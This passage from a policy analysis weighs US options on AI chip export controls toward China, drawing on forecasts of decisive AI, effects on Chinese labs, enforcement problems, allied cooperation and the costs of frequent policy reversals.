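Supporters of loosening controls also cite historical precedents, Winter-Levy reports. They argue that American controls on commercial satellites may have helped foreign rivals grow, and that Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution mainly lost British companies customers. But in both cases a foreign competitor could build the product within a reasonable time. ITIF itself overestimated Huawei's chips. It expected the Ascend 910C to perform on par with Nvidia's H100, but Feith reports that even the newer Ascend 950PR falls short of the H100.

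The remaining option is to restrict chip exports to rivals and promote the stack elsewhere. IFP's *America's AI Exports Program* and the Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* both take this position. The latter would concentrate on treaty allies and on undecided countries in the Global South. The foundation argues that companies left to themselves will pursue the most lucrative buyers and neglect important markets. Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) makes a similar complaint, that Washington has concentrated on a few wealthy dictatorships such as the United Arab Emirates.

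This policy is attractive because its two halves can help each other. Chips that do not go to Shenzhen can go to São Paulo, where Huawei has few to offer. The policy's weakness is that foreign buyers must depend on a supplier that has just shown, with the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, that it may cut them off. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* says the administration "set fire to its own strategy".

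American policy in December 2026 combines parts of all three. The government restricts rented access to the newest chips, runs an export programme and still licenses the older H200 for China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that sales of older chips needed no further limits, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*.

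### How soon AI becomes decisive

*US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a 2025 brief from the International Center for Law and Economics, traces the disagreement to two forecasts, of when AI will become powerful enough to transform economies and armies and of how many good chips China will be able to make by then.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in January 2025 that extremely powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027. On that forecast, chips matter even if China copies the best models, because a country needs computing power to run millions of copies of a model as well as to train it. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, doubts that chip bans will work if the important advances take ten years or more. By then, China will have built its own chip industry, and the bans will have cost American companies sales and encouraged their competitors. Thompson would drop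 the controls on finished chips and tighten those on the machines that make them.

Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who co-wrote the ATOM Report on model downloads, discounted the forecasts of AI executives because of their incentives and arrived at 2030 or slightly later. That date poses a problem for both sides. Chips sold to China in 2026 will be near the end of their useful lives by then, so banning their sale would do little to limit China's computing power in 2030. Controls on chipmaking machines and memory would do much more, because they determine what Chinese factories can produce that year.

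Events since the brief, including the June 2026 restriction of Anthropic's models, support the earlier dates. But a model can be dangerous without giving a country a decisive advantage. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whom Winter-Levy quotes, argue that technologies with many uses have historically shifted power in ways that were "broad, delayed, and shaped by indirect productivity spillovers". A country that puts adequate AI into every factory could gain more than a country that has the best model but makes little use of it.

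Forecasts of Chinese chip production vary just as much. Chinese companies are at least ten years behind in making the best chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. Yet the bank UBS thinks they could supply nearly 90 percent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025, according to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Both could be right, because market share doesn't measure the size of the market. If foreign chips disappeared from China, the domestic share would rise to 100 percent even though Chinese labs would have less computing power.

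A policymaker need not be sure of an early date to favour denial. Let *p* be the chance that decisive AI arrives while China is still short of chips, *G* the benefit of having denied it chips in that case, and *L* the sales and influence lost if it arrives later. Denial is worthwhile if

*p* > *L* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

A 25 percent chance is enough if the benefit, *G*, would be three times the loss, but it takes 50 percent if the two are equal. Two people who both think an early date is unlikely can therefore disagree about policy, because one thinks being wrong would do far more harm. Critics of the controls stress smuggling and efficient software because both reduce *G*.

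### What chip limits have done to Chinese labs

Until recently, the controls hurt Chinese companies' ability to run models more visibly than their ability to train them. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and soon acknowledged complaints that the model was painfully slow, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. A year later, the company suspended new subscriptions shortly after releasing Kimi K3. In November 2026, DeepSeek limited the length of documents its chatbot would read because it was moving computing power to training.

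AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) concluded that the controls had badly slowed Chinese chipmaking and kept Chinese companies from building AI data centres abroad, but had not seriously slowed improvements in model quality. It also cited media reports that up to 80 percent of the AI chips in China may have been idle, many of them in badly run data centres owned by state companies. The labs lacked chips in large, reliable clusters, so a national total can overstate how many chips they can use.

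The rule of November 2026 threatens training more directly. Mint cites IFP's estimate that rented foreign chips provide nearly a quarter of China's computing power and smuggled chips another fifth. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total, including rented chips, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. If both estimates are right, China would lose somewhat under 700,000 H100-equivalents if all renting ended. Beijing could make up most of that loss by admitting the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, if there are really that many.

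Companies began to report trouble within days:

- Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow down and updates would be late (Mint).
- Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's shortage of computing power could worsen over the next two years. Its Qwen models will increasingly train on Alibaba's own chips (Mint).
- Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November. One source said the rule could delay it into the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*.
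- Moonshot's major releases, now about six months apart, could be more than a year apart if it loses all its overseas computing power, a person familiar with the company said (Lin).

Bob Chen, a Shanghai investor quoted in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, called the short-term effect a "total lockdown". Companies that build applications on existing models noticed little effect, because few of them train their own models.

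Most of this evidence is prediction. The rule took effect on 19 November, so it can explain little of the delay to a model due that month. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal that shortages had repeatedly slowed their work over the past year, before the rule existed. American labs have also been blocking distillation of their models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that this blocking affects updates to existing models sooner, while the loss of rented chips affects the large training runs behind new ones.

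A rough calculation shows how much delay to expect. Effective computing is the number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use them. If it grows by a factor *g* each year and a lab keeps only a share *s* of its chips, the lab reaches any given level later by

delay in months = 12 × ln(1/*s*) ÷ ln(*g*)

CSIS cites estimates by Epoch AI that each year efficiency improves threefold and computing resources grow 4.6-fold. Multiplying these gives a *g* of 13.8. If a lab could add no new chips, only efficiency would grow and *g* would be 3.

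| Share of computing power lost | Delay if chips and efficiency both keep growing | Delay if only efficiency grows |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | About 1 month | About 3 months |
| 50% | About 3 months | About 8 months |
| 75% | About 6 months | About 15 months |

A loss of a quarter would thus be a modest setback if it were spread evenly over all Chinese labs, but some will lose more than others. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told Lin that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than others on overseas data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have stockpiles of Nvidia chips. Smaller labs such as Moonshot are unprofitable and need new models to raise money, so a six-month delay could put one out of business. The calculation leaves out that danger. It also covers only a one-time loss, and a lab whose supply grows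 more slowly from then on will keep falling further behind.

### Whether scarcity made Chinese labs more efficient

Critics of the controls reply that Chinese engineers learned to use chips more efficiently because they were scarce. Their usual example is DeepSeek's V3 model, which was trained on the H800. According to ICLE, DeepSeek's engineers compensated for the H800's slower interconnect by programming 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication. This was ingenious, but it left 15 percent fewer units for the model's own calculations.

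Jin and colleagues found that Chinese researchers put relatively more emphasis on saving computing power after the 2022 controls, including work on compressing models and running them on small devices. This fits the critics' account, but a change in research topics does not measure how much performance the research gained.

CSIS answers that every leading lab was already trying to become more efficient to save money, and that DeepSeek's parent company, a hedge fund, had been obsessed with efficiency before the controls began. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American labs could apply them to many more chips. ICLE adds that engineers who have to get around a slow connection have less time for other work. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

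The critics are probably right that scarcity led to some useful work. But the controls narrowed the gap only if that work helped the labs more than all the chips they went without would have, and nobody has shown that it did. DeepSeek is a poor test because it trained V3 on a chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China for about a year.

### Why the gap cannot settle the argument

Chinese models were recently about six months behind American ones, according to Mint. Opponents of controls conclude from the small size of the gap that the controls failed, while supporters conclude from its existence that they worked, but both need to know how large it would have been without controls. If it would have been two months, the controls added four months, whereas if it would have been eight, they shortened it by two months by pressuring Chinese labs to be more efficient.

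Without controls, American labs' models might also have been worse, because some of the chips they bought would have gone to China. CSIS thinks it entirely possible that China would be ahead. That is a guess, but it is based on China's large research output and its spending on data centres before the controls.

The gap is also hard to measure. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the gap, now three to six months, might grow to nine. It gives the leading American model 65 points on one index and the leading Chinese model 47, but the index's publisher had just changed its method, which lowered Chinese scores somewhat. Distillation also makes the gap harder to measure, although Chan told a House committee that it does not fully explain Chinese labs' progress.

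The November rule allows a better test than any so far, because it affects some labs much more than others. A researcher could compare the time between major models at Moonshot and Alibaba before and after the rule, then subtract the change at labs that already used Huawei's chips. The main difficulty is that American companies tightened their defences against distillation in the same months. Anthropic named both Z.ai and Moonshot in its complaints, so comparing those two would remove some of that effect.

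There is stronger evidence of what would have happened without controls in chipmaking. AI Frontiers reports that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC would have received its first extreme ultraviolet lithography machine in 2019 if the Dutch government had not blocked the sale under American pressure. Only one company makes these machines. SMIC would probably have bought more and might have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips.

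FDD (2025), a Washington research institute that supports the controls, says China's drive for self-sufficiency began before them. Figures from ITIF, which opposes most chip controls, support this, since China set up a national chip fund of 139 billion yuan in 2014. It followed with funds of 204 billion in 2019, 47 percent larger than the first, and 344 billion in 2024, 69 percent larger than the second. The controls may have strengthened a drive that was already under way.

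### What each policy asks of an agency

Chip controls let an agency regulate large quantities of chips with few decisions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee examined 21 applications from Nvidia and AMD that covered more than 3.4 million chips, an average of about 160,000 per application. But no licence officer reviewed any of the more than one billion downloads of Chinese open-weight models.

But chips are hard to count. According to CSIS, smugglers have copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines before an inspection. American prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI has to estimate the number of smuggled chips by simulation, using indictments, press reports and the number of resellers in China. Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it had deployed technology to track its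 chips' location, which should help.

An agency also needs to understand the product. In 2022 the officials who wrote the first chip rule assumed Nvidia would need years to design a chip that complied with it. CSIS reports that they did not know Nvidia could blow tiny fuses on a finished A100 to slow its connections. By December 2022 officials realised the rule was not working as intended, but they did not change it until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China over roughly that year exceeded $9 billion, though not all of that was for AI chips.

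Under the November 2026 rule, the agency must also find out who is using a chip. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a seller has to look beyond a data centre's direct customers to any company that trains or provides models for a Chinese company. Malaysia will require data centres to disclose their chip imports and power use, but power use is little help in identifying customers. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the 758 chips it takes to exceed the rule's limit use about half a megawatt, or half a percent of the power in a 100-megawatt data centre.

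People in the industry told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese companies are already exploring data centres in the United States and Europe through local firms with no obvious ties to China. Inspectors could at least visit those buildings and ask for contracts. Under a control on models or code, inspectors would have to judge people they never meet, which Anthropic could not do in June.

Even a good check on users would mostly flag legitimate ones. Suppose a model has 10 million users, 10,000 of whom are barred from it, and a check flags 95 percent of those barred and 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 9,500 barred users and 99,900 legitimate ones, so about 91 percent of those flagged would be legitimate. A data-centre inspector deals with far fewer customers and can investigate each of them.

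| Policy | What the agency has to do | Where it is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Keep chips at the centre | Set limits, trace chips, find out who rents them | Smuggling, hidden tenants, new chip designs |
| Loosen and compete | Screen buyers for military ties, keep the newest chips and machines back | Civilian buyers who share chips with the military |
| Restrict and promote | All the tracing, plus choosing and supporting foreign deals | Too few staff, and deals that needed no help |
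| Restrict software, models or meetings | Judge individual users, contributors and conversations | Innocent people excluded, copies out of reach |

Promotion avoids the problem of judging users, but it needs diplomats. IFP reports that American officials spent a year in intensive talks on AI with the United Arab Emirates before the president's visit in May 2025. It adds that they could not hold such talks with dozens of countries at once.

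### What allies have to contribute

Controls on chipmaking need only a few governments to cooperate, mainly the Netherlands and Japan for machines and South Korea for memory. Companies in those countries lose sales as a result. ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, made 29 percent of its sales in China in 2023, according to ICLE. The Netherlands and Japan still adopted controls similar to the American ones after October 2022. Supporters of this part of the policy, including ITIF and Thompson, agree on little else.

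Rules on data centres involve many more countries. Commerce has said it may respond to governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and Entity List designations, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also burdens friendly countries. Israeli companies designing advanced chips cannot qualify as "authorized" designers, so those without prior approval face immediate disruption at the factories that make their chips, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

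Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips alone are no longer a lasting chokepoint. It recommends that the United States and its partners also limit what people can ask advanced models to do, and verify who accesses them through the cloud. Several controls would be harder for a rival to get around than one. But these measures would bring back the difficulty of judging users, and every country with a capable model would have to apply them. Allied governments could start with the largest cloud customers, since there are few enough of them to manage.

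ICLE points out a risk of chip controls that most of the debate leaves out. China and the United States both depend on chips from Taiwan, so a war there would hurt both. If China can no longer buy Taiwan's best chips, it has less to lose from an attack. The effect is real but probably limited, since Taiwan also makes ordinary chips for cars and appliances, which the AI controls do not cover. Promotion does not carry this risk, but it would make allies more dependent on the United States. Many governments want American technology without that dependence, and IFP expects countries such as Brazil and Indonesia to hedge between Washington and Beijing.

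### The cost of frequent reversals

Washington has changed course often enough to weaken any of the three policies. It blocked the H20 and then allowed it, abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, and suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of a trade deal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) observed that the government was opening H200 sales the same month Congress moved to restrict remote access, which left the government's aim unclear. Nvidia lost $5.5 billion on the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with earlier rules.

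The government is also publicly divided. BIS announced the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, called this distancing unprecedented, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips*. Foreign companies do not know how firmly BIS will enforce a rule it seems not to have wanted.

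Alternating between bans and sales can be worse than sticking with either. Suppose chips last four years and the government allows sales every other year. If Chinese companies buy twice as many in the open years, they own as many chips as they would without a ban, and they still have a strong reason to develop substitutes. Scarce supply would keep them from fully doubling their orders, but the stockpiles at Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance suggest that large companies buy ahead.

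A government can have good reasons to change its policy, and it should drop a control that no longer works. Reversals would do less harm if BIS published in advance what would lead it to tighten or loosen a rule. It could use a level of Huawei output for chip sales, and the share of customers who renew without a subsidy for promotion.

### Which policy follows from which beliefs

The choice depends on three beliefs. In the table, decisive AI comes "soon" if it arrives before about 2030, the earliest Epoch AI thinks Huawei could make chips on a very large scale. Huawei's output is "low" if it stays below a tenth of Nvidia's, measured in computing power, a threshold chosen here for illustration. Demand in third countries is "strong" if buyers there would pay for American AI without a permanent subsidy.

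The evidence is firmest for the belief about Huawei's output, which current estimates put well inside the "low" range. That could change if CXMT, the Chinese memory maker, improves its HBM3 production. It can use only about a fifth of the HBM3 memory it produces, according to Mint, and a sharp improvement would remove the tightest limit on Huawei. It could also change if Chinese chips prove able to sustain long training runs, and Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether they can.

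All eight rows assume that controls on chipmaking machines stay in place, because even most advocates of looser chip rules want to keep them. None includes restrictions on frameworks or standards meetings, which would require much more checking while denying a rival much less.

| Decisive AI | Huawei's output | Third-country demand | Policy that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon | Low | Weak | Keep chips at the centre; promotion would find few buyers |
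| Soon | Low | Strong | Restrict and promote, and send scarce chips to third countries |
| Soon | High | Weak | Keep chips at the centre, with most effort on machines and memory |
| Soon | High | Strong | Restrict and promote quickly, because Huawei can export too |
| Later | Low | Weak | Loosen controls on older chips, if Beijing lets them in |
| Later | Low | Strong | Restrict and promote, because early sales abroad may last |
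| Later | High | Weak | Loosen and compete; denial no longer achieves much |
| Later | High | Strong | Loosen and compete in China, and promote the stack elsewhere |
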